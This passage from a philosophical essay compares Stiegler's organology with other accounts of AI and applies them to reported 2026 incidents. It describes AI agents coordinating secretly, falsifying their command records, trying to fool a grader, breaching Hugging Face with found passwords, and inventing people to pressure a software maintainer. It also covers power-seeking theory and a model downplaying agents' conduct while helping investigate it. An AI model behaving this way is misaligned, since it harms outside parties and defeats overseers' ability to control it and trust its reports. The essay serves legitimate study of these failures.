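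"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that companies will always be tempted to hand whole jobs over to AI. Against an argument like Gwern's, it argues that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Its best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But the paper acknowledges that the market didn't punish social media companies in the same way, because it is hard to trace a harm to a recommendation feed. Doctors' gradual loss of a skill would also be hard to trace to an AI product, so the market probably wouldn't punish the supplier for it.

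*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that the thesis's core claim is about the long causal chain between AI's abilities and its effects, and that this claim seems almost tautological to readers who already accept it. A better AI model therefore doesn't count against the thesis, though the guide also says that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI starts to improve itself recursively. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects much of the thesis, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it.

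Kapoor and Narayanan made further concessions in two pieces from May 2026. In one, written with three colleagues for their newsletter, they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They found the claim misleading, partly because the prompt was thousands of lines long. But they counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

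*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that an attacker, unlike a company, doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption by institutions therefore gives little protection against misuse, and none against a system that does damage while its developers are still testing it. This is one reason the Hugging Face attack matters to this debate.

### Large models as cultural and social technologies

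The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think it is a mistake to describe large models as agents. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that these models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing and libraries do, and that the models also reorganise it, as markets and bureaucracies do. A market price reduces countless facts about production and demand to one number, which is useful even though it leaves out nearly everything. A language model similarly gives an incomplete summary of human writing.

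On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot's personality is a storytelling device, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to characters like Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from being one. They worry about simplified measures that hide what matters, as when central banks watched a few variables before the 2008 financial crisis and paid little attention to housing. They also worry that models will make culture more uniform, and that the models' owners will profit at the expense of the people whose work the models summarise. They recommend that computer scientists work with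 social scientists, who have studied such problems before, and that people build institutions to temper the technology, as editors and libel law did for print.

Of the four accounts, the one by Farrell and colleagues is the closest to organology, but they class institutions as a kind of technology, whereas Stiegler counts them as separate organs. They explain better than he did what markets and models have in common.

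Farrell and Shalizi go further in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), repeating that it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This claim is too strong. A tax office is a social technology, but it also bills people and takes them to court. A system can summarise what people have written and still act on the world, particularly if its developers trained it by rewarding success.

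### The five accounts side by side

| Account | Unit of analysis | Source of danger | Role of institutions | Remedy | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (a design choice) | One system and its user | A system that carries out its own plans | Small, since the user decides | The system reports plans and a person acts | Users can't tell good plans from bad ones, even with explanations |
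| AI services (mainly a forecast) | All AI services and the research that produces them | Misuse, and agents with open-ended goals | They set the tasks and their limits | Bounded tasks, and systems that check one another | One all-purpose agent does most work, including AI research, better than many services |
| Normal technology (description, forecast and prescription) | The path from invention to widespread use | Accidents, misuse and concentrated power | They slow adoption and provide most defences | Resilience, and controls outside the model | AI spreads quickly through high-stakes work, or outside controls repeatedly fail |
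| Cultural and social technology (a description) | The circulation of information among people | Distortion, uniformity and unequal power | They temper the technology | New institutions, and design informed by social science | Large models test beliefs against the world and form new goals of their own |
| General organology (a description with some predictions) | Bodies, tools and institutions together | Loss of knowledge, and tools that change too fast for people to adapt | Tools form them and can damage them | Practices of care | People rely on AI for years and keep their skills without special practice |

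Nobody can refute a design choice, so the entry for tool AI describes how the design could fail. The test for organology could refute its claim about skills but not the historical parts of the theory.

### How far the pressure to act affects organology

Organology can also apply to AI that acts on its own, since the platforms that interested Stiegler already act without waiting for instructions. He also thought that artificial organs were selected in the market for their profitability, and Gwern in effect explains in more detail how this selection would work among AI systems.

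The argument is a stronger objection to Stiegler's remedy. Hospital trainees need time to write their own notes first. If a rival hospital skips this exercise and treats more patients for the same money, the competition that turns tools into agents will also discourage this practice of care. A hospital can resist for a while, but a lasting solution probably needs a rule that binds both hospitals, such as making the exercise a required part of medical training.

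Organology raises a problem for tool AI. Karnofsky relies on the user to reject a bad plan, which is a safeguard only as long as the user knows enough to do so. A doctor who has accepted a tool's treatment plans for ten years still makes the final decision, but she may have become worse at it.

### Where organology breaks with normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Stiegler on many points. They reject technological determinism, and they think people are powerful because of their tools, since modern bodies and brains differ little from those of distant ancestors. Much of this is also close to Lotka's view.

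Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Stiegler about what tools do to the people who use them. In their guide they expect advances in AI to improve human abilities in many cases, and they count what people can do with their tools as human ability. They also predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Stiegler would ask how the checkers will learn the work, because someone who has never summarised a case will struggle to check summaries. Narayanan and Kapoor do warn that a person who has to approve every decision may become a rubber stamp. They attribute this to the pressure to avoid slowing down the automation, whereas Stiegler would add that the person may no longer know enough to object.

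In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor find doctors' use of AI reassuring, even though medicine is a dangerous field, because most of the uses are mundane. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors use AI, but that figure includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. For Stiegler, people can still learn or practise a skill through a mundane task. A doctor dictating a note has to decide what belongs in it, and she does much less of this when software drafts the note from her conversation with the patient.

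Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a technology can spread only as fast as organisations adapt to it, while Stiegler says that technology changes faster than organisations can adapt. Both can be right, because individuals can use a technology before their institutions have adapted to it. A pupil can have a chatbot write tonight's essay, though her school may need years to change how it assesses pupils. The guide comes close to admitting this when it says that people had time to get used to the internet while prices fell and websites multiplied, whereas new AI abilities now reach everyone at once.

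In the normal-technology argument, the school's slowness mainly delays change, which gives everyone time to think. But the teacher can already no longer tell from an essay what the pupil understands, even though the school hasn't adopted AI, so disadjustment can damage an institution that does nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize such damage. They list the decline of the free press and the erosion of social trust among the serious risks, and they want governments to protect both. However, they think AI amplifies existing weaknesses, and elsewhere they rely on regulation, legal liability and professional codes to keep AI in check. If AI weakens the professions and the press, those checks will be weaker too. In their 2026 reply they concede that the American government is bad at the policymaking that resilience requires, but they blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure. Organology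 suggests that AI could become another cause.

The best evidence for the normal technology view is how little people were using AI. "AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. People can't have lost many skills at work in so little time. But the figure is now two years old, and we can learn little from an average of this kind about a trainee who uses AI for every note she writes.

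## Whether an autonomous AI agent can still be called an organ

The hospital's software drafts notes because doctors need them, and it stops when the consultation ends. Companies now run AI agents that work for hours or days without anyone watching. In July 2026, about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. If a system finds its own means to an end and looks for another when one fails, calling it an organ may hide its most important feature.

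### Predicting a machine by its goal

Alignment researchers took their notion of a goal from Daniel Dennett, whose book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work it out from physics. We can assume that the thing works as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or we can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as if it had beliefs and desires and expecting it to do what makes sense given them. People who play against a chess program assume it wants to win, so they can expect it to take an unguarded queen without tracing its circuits.

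In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett compared this to compressing a picture. A pattern in a field of dots is real if someone can use it to describe the dots more briefly than by listing them, even with a few mistakes. A goal is a pattern of this kind. "It is trying to win" takes five words and covers an enormous number of possible games. The stance gains us almost nothing for a thermostat, because a description of the wiring is about as short and predicts just as well. Dennett's test doesn't require a machine to have an inner life, so a follower of Stiegler can't answer it by saying that machines don't really want anything.

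Goals of very different kinds can also lead to similar behaviour. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this *instrumental convergence*. A toy case shows the logic. Suppose a machine can go through a door into a single room, or down a corridor to *k* other rooms, and its goal gives every room a value drawn independently from the same range. The best room is equally likely to be any of them, so

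$$P(\text{the corridor is the better choice})=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If nine of the ten rooms open off the corridor, the machine should take the corridor nine times in ten, although it places no value on corridors. Internet access and other people's passwords are like the corridor because they keep many options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorem is about perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, but real developers don't build perfect planners or choose goals at random. The theorem therefore makes such behaviour unsurprising but doesn't show how common it is.

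Training is another reason to expect goals, because rewarding outcomes also reinforces methods the developers never intended. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a model that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The model found a way to reach the original, copied it, and got the reward. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack.

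### How long agents can work alone

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how demanding a task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the newer Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

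A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone for five hours. Most office work also lacks the clear scoring that such tests need. The horizon measures ability, which a system could have without any goal of its own.

Time horizons bear on the argument indirectly. Something usually goes wrong during a long task, so to finish it, a system has to notice the problem and find a way around it. No designer can list these workarounds in advance, so as tasks get longer, we can predict the system's behavior less from its design and more from its goal.

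### What the agents did in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. The instructions ruled out other routes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, and it turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to see the most its models could do.

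The agents shared a service for installing software, and on 8 July some of them began using it to leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

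Within hours the agents worked out how to reconstruct the flags. They didn't submit them, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had got the wrong way. So they looked for ways to deceive the grader. One agent took over a predecessor's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain such entries. As far as METR could tell, all of them were small tests.

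On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. Over the next three days agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code. Most were trying to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI hadn't set up a grader that read the records, so the reconstructed flags would have passed.

### The agents' reasons

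OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and classes it as *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. METR used an AI tool to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The tool classified 97 as wanting access to the grader or information about it, though METR had no time to check these classifications closely. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered telling a human, and none did. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face engineer thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but an AI can be a goal-directed agent without malice.

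I think the missing grader supports the agent picture more strongly than METR or OpenAI suggests. Someone who knew every component of OpenAI's set-up, but not what the agents believed, could not have explained why they spent days trying to fool a program that didn't exist. To explain it, we have to attribute a false belief and a goal to the agents, which means taking the intentional stance.

The agents' behaviour also varied with what they stood to gain. One agent had built a device that would report on the grader after the agent's run ended. It removed the device minutes before submitting because it estimated that keeping the device might spoil its result. Agents that thought the grader would disqualify them anyway were more willing to volunteer for experiments that could end their runs.

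Some of those volunteers also gave up whatever chance they had of passing to help the others, so assuming that each agent wanted to pass its own test predicts their behaviour badly. Assuming that the group wanted a general way to fool the grader predicts it better, but that goal belongs to no single system, and the standard definitions of alignment apply to single systems. The investigators also differ about what the agents wanted. OpenAI emphasises stolen solutions, whereas METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. Rajcic and Søgaard warn that the choice of options affects which goal one finds, and that applies here too, although on either account the agents were trying to cheat.

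### What OpenAI had arranged

Security analysts and journalists have already interpreted the incident in institutional terms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the warnings the company missed, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Neither uses Stiegler's terms. The organological reading that follows applies his theory to the case and does not summarise anything his followers have written about it.

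It would begin with the tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks probably could not be solved by the permitted route. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and agents with more time were more likely to join the board.

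In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note asking others for it, and more notes followed. OpenAI trained the research model while this improvised board existed, and found that training had rewarded agents for using such channels. The company had also deliberately taught its models to work together through an official tool, and it valued models that didn't give up. The shared service helped shape the model, which then changed what the service was used for. This is close to what Stiegler meant by saying that organs form one another.

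People had chances to stop it. An alarm on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff let the test continue. In early July the agents' traffic took the service down. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and started over, but the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood what the message board meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI noticed the activity behind the attack only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Stiegler's concept of disadjustment describes this well, because the models had changed faster than the routines for supervising them.

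No outside body had the power to investigate either. OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, could remove non-public information from the report, and gave the investigators no access to the main model, which it had also closed to its own researchers. METR praises the company's openness, with some reason, but it could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed shortly before the inquiry began that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, ideally through independent researchers. In September, METR's president testified on the subject before a Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

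This reading explains why the attack happened at that company and at that time, and why nobody stopped it. It is much less useful for predicting what the agents would do next. Knowing about the impossible tasks and the badly isolated network would not be enough to expect an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

### Agents on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise in which AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who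 refused to accept the code.

Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, and the other two from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with Sol, and none of the 44 with other models. This is evidence that the model matters as well as its surroundings, though the numbers are small.

AISI also blames its own setup. Mistakes in the instructions made some runs look impossible to complete without going outside the exercise, and nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked. OpenAI adds, in its account of the same runs, that the agents had a list of forbidden systems but no explicit rules about using the open internet. However, AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so tasks that looked impossible can't be the whole cause.

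Programmers habitually review a stranger's code before accepting it, and this ordinary practice of care stopped the worst attempt. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, and a tired volunteer might have approved the code.

Some incidents fit the agent picture poorly. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked to produce examples of using web pages, came across a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it to the police, whose system classed it as spam. The model's instructions had forbidden several sensitive actions but hadn't mentioned submitting forms. The model faced no obstacle and didn't need the police for anything. It carelessly carried out a routine demonstration with real forms, and tighter limits on the demonstration would have prevented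 the incident.

### Yuk Hui's organising machines

Stiegler described technical objects, from flints onward, as inorganic matter that people have organised. Yuk Hui argues in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) that this description no longer fits machines that run on feedback. Such a machine feeds the result of one operation into the next, which Hui calls *recursivity*, so it can adjust to events its designer didn't foresee and even make use of them. In his phrase, the inorganic has gone from being organised to organising. He mainly means large systems such as platforms and automated cities, which people live inside more than they use. He doesn't conclude that these systems are alive.

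This amendment is the Stiegler school's best resource for dealing with autonomous agents, because it drops the assumption that a person has to hold the tool. It also fits the message board well, although Hui's book predates the board. Nobody planned the board. One agent left a message and others answered. When the list of messages got too long, an agent set up an inbox and another copied the idea. The agents later developed rules for putting a project on hold or vetoing an action. One agent that was considering emailing the owner of a dataset asked the others first and dropped the plan after a veto. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

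In Stiegler's terms, the agents had produced tertiary retention, because the board kept what they learned after their runs ended. They had also produced a crude social organ, though it worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky step and allowed about forty seconds for objections. The theory still has an advantage here, because it can describe how the board developed and a list of each agent's goals cannot.

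Hui extends organology to machines that organise, but his idea doesn't identify such a machine's goal, which one still needs to know to predict what it will do next. A thermostat that learns a household's habits is also recursive, and so is a recommender. To predict that hundreds of agents would drop their other projects on the morning of 11 July, one needs to know what they were looking for at Hugging Face.

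### Experiments that could separate the readings

If the behaviour comes mainly from the model, it should change when researchers put a different model in the same situation. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic tested this by restarting the AISI exercise from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The replays started from a point that Mythos 5 had reached by itself, so 83 per cent is not its rate in ordinary runs, but the models still behaved very differently in the same situation.

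If the behaviour comes mainly from the arrangement, it should change when the same model works in a different arrangement. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. This result fits the organ reading, but it also fits the agent reading, because those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, and an agent with different instructions may have a different goal.

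According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI researchers made a narrower change. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 was working from to say plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. When the researchers asked the model whether continuing would be harmful, it often agreed that it would, then continued anyway. It sometimes wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The result suggests that a warning in the model's surroundings may do little if the model can explain it away.

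The newest models show how much the two factors can interact. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one test and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But Socket also points out that OpenAI's safety document for Astra describes outside tests in which the model created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain public software. Astra's perfect score in one test therefore didn't show that staying within bounds was a fixed property of the model.

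None of these experiments quite separates a goal from a habit, but animal psychologists have a way to do that. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellets. In a later experiment by Adams, rats with much longer training kept pressing anyway, as if from habit.

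Researchers could do something similar with a saved transcript by restarting the agent just before the attack and telling it, credibly, that its flag had already counted. An agent whose goal was to pass should stop. If it attacked anyway, either it had another goal or training had made such attacks a habit, and further changes to the situation could show which. A related test occurred naturally in early July, when OpenAI closed the flaws and wiped the board. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate and another way to reach the internet. A system with a goal would be expected to behave this way, but the new agents had trained while the earlier board existed, so they may also have been repeating something that had worked before.

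The organ reading needs its own experiment. METR found that the few agents that considered alerting someone often saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was "No user". Researchers could rerun the same tasks with the same model and goal, but let every agent report a broken task to a person who replies and can excuse the agent from it. If the attacks nearly vanished, the lack of such an institution would have been a large part of the cause. If agents ignored the channel, or reported the task and attacked anyway, better supervision would have to include stopping agents as well as hearing their reports.

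### How one system can be both

A blind woman may depend on her guide dog as she would on a cane, and years of walking with it change how she gets about. The dog functions as an organ in Stiegler's broad sense, but it can still want to chase a squirrel. These descriptions are compatible because the first is about what the woman depends on and the second is used to predict what the dog will do.

An AI system is a technical organ if people's abilities depend on it, and a goal-directed agent if treating it as one is the best way to predict it, so it can be both. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which attributes it to both the model and its surroundings. But a system can be a dangerous agent before many people depend on it. The research model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to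 release. Hardly anyone relied on it, so an investigator who looked only for dependence would have found it late.

Some of the stronger claims can't all be true. If technical organs took their aims only from the people and institutions around them, no one could explain why agents pursued a plan that went against their developer's wishes, their instructions and, in many cases, their own stated scruples. Farrell and Shalizi's view that seeing such systems as agents in the making is a category error doesn't account for this either. On the other side, no score for a single model could have captured how agents used a board to divide up work that none of them would have finished alone.

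GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack, and it was also used to investigate it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on Sol. The investigators depended on Sol for what they could know, so it can reasonably be called their technical organ. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and played down what those agents had done. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they could not rule it out.

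## Philosophers' objections to the organ theory

Most of the philosophers who criticized Stiegler's theory wrote before ChatGPT appeared and were thinking of factories, films and flint tools. Autonomous AI agents have since given philosophers another reason to object. Some of the earlier objections concern how Stiegler wrote, and a hospital or a regulator could ignore them. Others limit what anyone can conclude from calling a language model an organ.

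### Certainty about collapse

In 2024 the journal *Philosophy Today* published a special issue on "The Truth of Stiegler". In his contribution, *Crediting Stiegler*, co-editor Gerald Moore reports the issue's complaints about Stiegler's later books. David-François Sebbah finds an "almost oracular tone" in them. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy thinks that from about 2010 Stiegler coined words without developing them, often promising to explain them in books that never appeared. One such word is *neganthropy*, roughly the order and diversity that people create against a general drift towards disorder. Moore grants that the later work lacks the evidence to support its claims about a collapsing society.

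Stiegler's certainty is awkward because he accused computerised capitalism of the same fault. Moore answers with Stiegler's own ideas about exhaustion. Worn-out people cling to what they already believe, much as the alcoholic described by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson clings to drinking as part of who he is. Moore suspects that Stiegler was exhausted too, which wouldn't make him wrong. Exhaustion may well explain his tone, but the evidence is still missing.

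The lack of evidence is the more serious problem, as one of Moore's examples shows. Stiegler valued truth for its power to heal, and he wanted amateurs to take part in research. His last essay discusses a June 2020 scandal in which The Lancet retracted an article on the dangers of treating Covid-19 with hydroxychloroquine because the article's data were of dubious origin. The drug's supporters also saw themselves as challenging the experts, so Moore asks how we can tell amateurs who do real research from people who have found a theory they like. He finds no easy answer in Stiegler. In this case the answer came from large randomised trials, which found that the drug didn't help hospital patients.

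None of this bears on whether trainee doctors who rely on software write worse notes. A researcher could study that without Stiegler's ideas about neganthropy and the collapse of society, but she couldn't cite his later books as proof that AI is making people stupid.

### Whether software resembles an organ

Feyles (2022), in *Two Problems of the Biological Philosophy of Technology*, examines the habit of describing machines as if they were living things. Simondon had good reasons for the comparison. A part from an advanced engine is useless in any other engine, as a lion's tooth would be to a zebra, whereas a hammer's handle will also fit an axe. A single part can do several jobs, as when an engine's cooling fins also stiffen the cylinder head. A locomotive needs its railway much as an animal needs its habitat.

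Feyles accepts these likenesses, but he points out that Simondon also denied that machines reproduce, perceive meaning or have intentions. Simondon called the robot with a will of its own a myth, though that is harder to maintain now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. Stiegler was less careful, writing that in technical objects "inorganic matter organizes itself", then saying that they have only a "quasi" selfhood. Feyles recommends using the comparison to guide the study of machines, without concluding that machines are in any sense alive.

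Even a real likeness between an artifact and a living thing may prove little. Leroi-Gourhan observed that a tuna, a whale and a boat have similar shapes because water resists all three in the same way. That explains the boat's shape but gives us no reason to call a boat healthy or sick.

The word "organ" also suggests a function. On one common account in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is the reason animals have hearts. On this account, a video recommender's function is probably to keep people watching advertisements, since that is why the company built and kept it. A recommender that ruins a teenager's sleep would then be working properly. To call that a failure, we need a separate argument that her sleep matters more than the advertising, because calling the recommender an organ doesn't establish this.

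Pasquinelli (2017), in *The Automaton of the Anthropocene*, similarly questions applying homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps itself in balance, to economies and institutions. He finds this troublesome because capitalism keeps burning more fuel and filling larger databases.

A defender of Stiegler can reply that "organ" and "pharmakon" are metaphors, and are most useful when treated as metaphors. Taken literally, the claim that technology is a drug means only that it has good and bad effects, which everybody knew. As a metaphor, it raises more interesting questions about doses, withdrawal and placebos. For example, a green tick beside a note in a software program might make a doctor feel that she had checked the note, much as canned laughter may leave a viewer feeling that he has laughed. This is a good defence of the metaphor as a source of questions, but it would take an experiment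 to find out whether the tick really has that effect.

Feyles also objects that the biological approach describes hardware but not software. A search engine doesn't extend any bodily gesture, and it isn't a machine with closely fitted parts. He proposes treating programs as a kind of writing in Derrida's very broad sense, which includes film and computer code. The objection is more damaging to Simondon than to Stiegler, who already treated software as stored memory.

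Language models don't fit neatly on either side of Feyles's division. Nobody wrote their weights the way a programmer writes code. A single weight is also as useless outside its own network as the lion's tooth is to the zebra, whereas programmers often reuse pieces of ordinary software. By that test, a language model is more like an organism than most programs are.

### Flint, monkeys and the origin of culture

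Vaccari (2009), in *Unweaving the Program*, objects that Stiegler uses *technics*, his word for tools and techniques in general, to explain nearly everything about people. In *Technics and Time*, Stiegler argues that humans and technics emerged together, when worked flint began to preserve experience beyond an individual's life. Vaccari replies that stone tools dominate the archaeological record but were probably not the first tools. Human ancestors likely used bone, wood and objects they found.

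He also thinks that Stiegler gives too little credit to social life. The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces the growth of human culture to our ability to understand that other people have intentions, which lets us learn from them. Even monkeys can keep a technique going through the behaviour of the group, without any artefact to store it. In the 1950s, a macaque on the Japanese island of Koshima began to wash sweet potatoes in a stream, and the habit spread. The monkeys later switched to seawater, apparently because they liked the salt, and their descendants were still doing it many years later.

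Stiegler allowed in a footnote that great apes pass on experience and that the process therefore began before humans. He also regarded language as inseparable from technics. This protects his theory but also weakens it, because if speech and gesture are technical, nobody could ever find a human culture without technics. The claim that technics made us human would then mean little more than that culture made us human.

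Vaccari thinks Stiegler also stretches the word "program", using it for television schedules, newspaper layouts, political platforms and habits. Stiegler modelled these on the genetic program, relying on a 1970 statement by the biologist François Jacob that such a program can't learn from experience. But biologists no longer think of genes as complete instructions, since conditions in the cell help determine what a gene produces. Vaccari thinks cultural knowledge is also more than stored instructions. Bodies and institutions have to do a great deal of work to make sure that people read a text correctly or use a tool properly.

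General organology seems to answer Vaccari, because none of its three kinds of organ comes first. But Stiegler's explanations tend to start with the tool, and anyone who applies them to AI could easily do the same. If trainees' notes get worse after the hospital buys its software, the cause might be a cut in teaching hours that same year. A researcher needs to check this before blaming the software.

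Vaccari also suggests that Stiegler's argument might work better if he limited it to media and cognitive technologies. The argument explains little about water wheels or perfume-making. This restriction would barely affect the theory's application to AI, since a language model is plainly a cognitive technology.

### Sensors that leave nothing to remember

The media theorist Mark Hansen admires Stiegler and agrees that it makes little sense to study media apart from the people they affect. But he objects that Stiegler explains technology's influence on the mind entirely through memory. For Stiegler, what a device stores is something a person could have experienced, even if nobody did. This works well for a film or a recorded song, but Hansen thinks it is poorly suited to explaining what happens to people surrounded by sensors.

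A car might measure how often the driver blinks and how firmly she grips the wheel, and correct the steering when she seems tired. These measurements aren't a memory of anything she could have experienced. The car may also respond before she notices she is tired, so it can change how she drives without giving her anything to remember.

A follower of Stiegler could point out that Stiegler wrote about platforms that record people's behaviour, predict it and act on the predictions. The scheme of three organs also covers the car, since it includes the driver's reflexes, the sensors and the rules for licensing driver and car. But Hansen's objection does count against the further claim that technology forms people mainly through stored memory.

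How much this matters for AI depends on the system. A chatbot's answer is text that someone reads and may remember, so Stiegler's account of memory applies to it fairly well. But if an insurer's model uses the steering data to set the driver's premium, she can't learn to use the model well, because she may not know it exists. Any practice of care would have to begin with someone else, such as an inspector with the power to examine the model or a legislature that makes the insurer disclose it.

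### Workers and owners

In *Technoreformism*, a review of Stiegler's *The Decadence of Industrial Democracies*, Bunyard (2012) objects to what he sees as Stiegler's classless view of capitalism. As Bunyard reads him, Stiegler argues that every society has some form of grammatization, which can be both poison and cure. Since the present form is capitalism, Stiegler concludes that politics should aim to turn capitalism itself into the cure. He gives much of this work to intellectuals and artists, who are supposed to restore people's faith in society.

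Bunyard finds this contradictory because Stiegler blames the crisis on capitalism's demand for profit, then expects a better capitalism to solve it. Capital would still need to make a profit, regardless of the quality of people's lives. In Bunyard's view, Stiegler ends up preferring "good" capitalism to "bad" capitalism while leaving the basis of both unchanged.

Manche (2021), in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, traces the difficulty to a footnote in which Marx calls for a history of "the productive organs of social man". She argues that in the German, studying technology helps to uncover the social relations of production, but the French translation Stiegler cites can suggest that technology creates those relations. Stiegler considers even Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, a victim of proletarianization, because algorithms took over his kind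 of financial judgement.

Stiegler dates the industrial revolution from James Watt's meeting with the entrepreneur Matthew Boulton. Manche objects that this ignores the cheap labour that helped steam replace water power. Pasquinelli, who isn't writing about Stiegler, takes a similar account from the historian Andreas Malm. In Malm's account, factory owners switched to coal because it gave them steadier power and let them build in towns, where most of the workers lived, not because it was cheaper or more abundant than water. Someone who starts with the engine could easily miss why factory owners wanted it.

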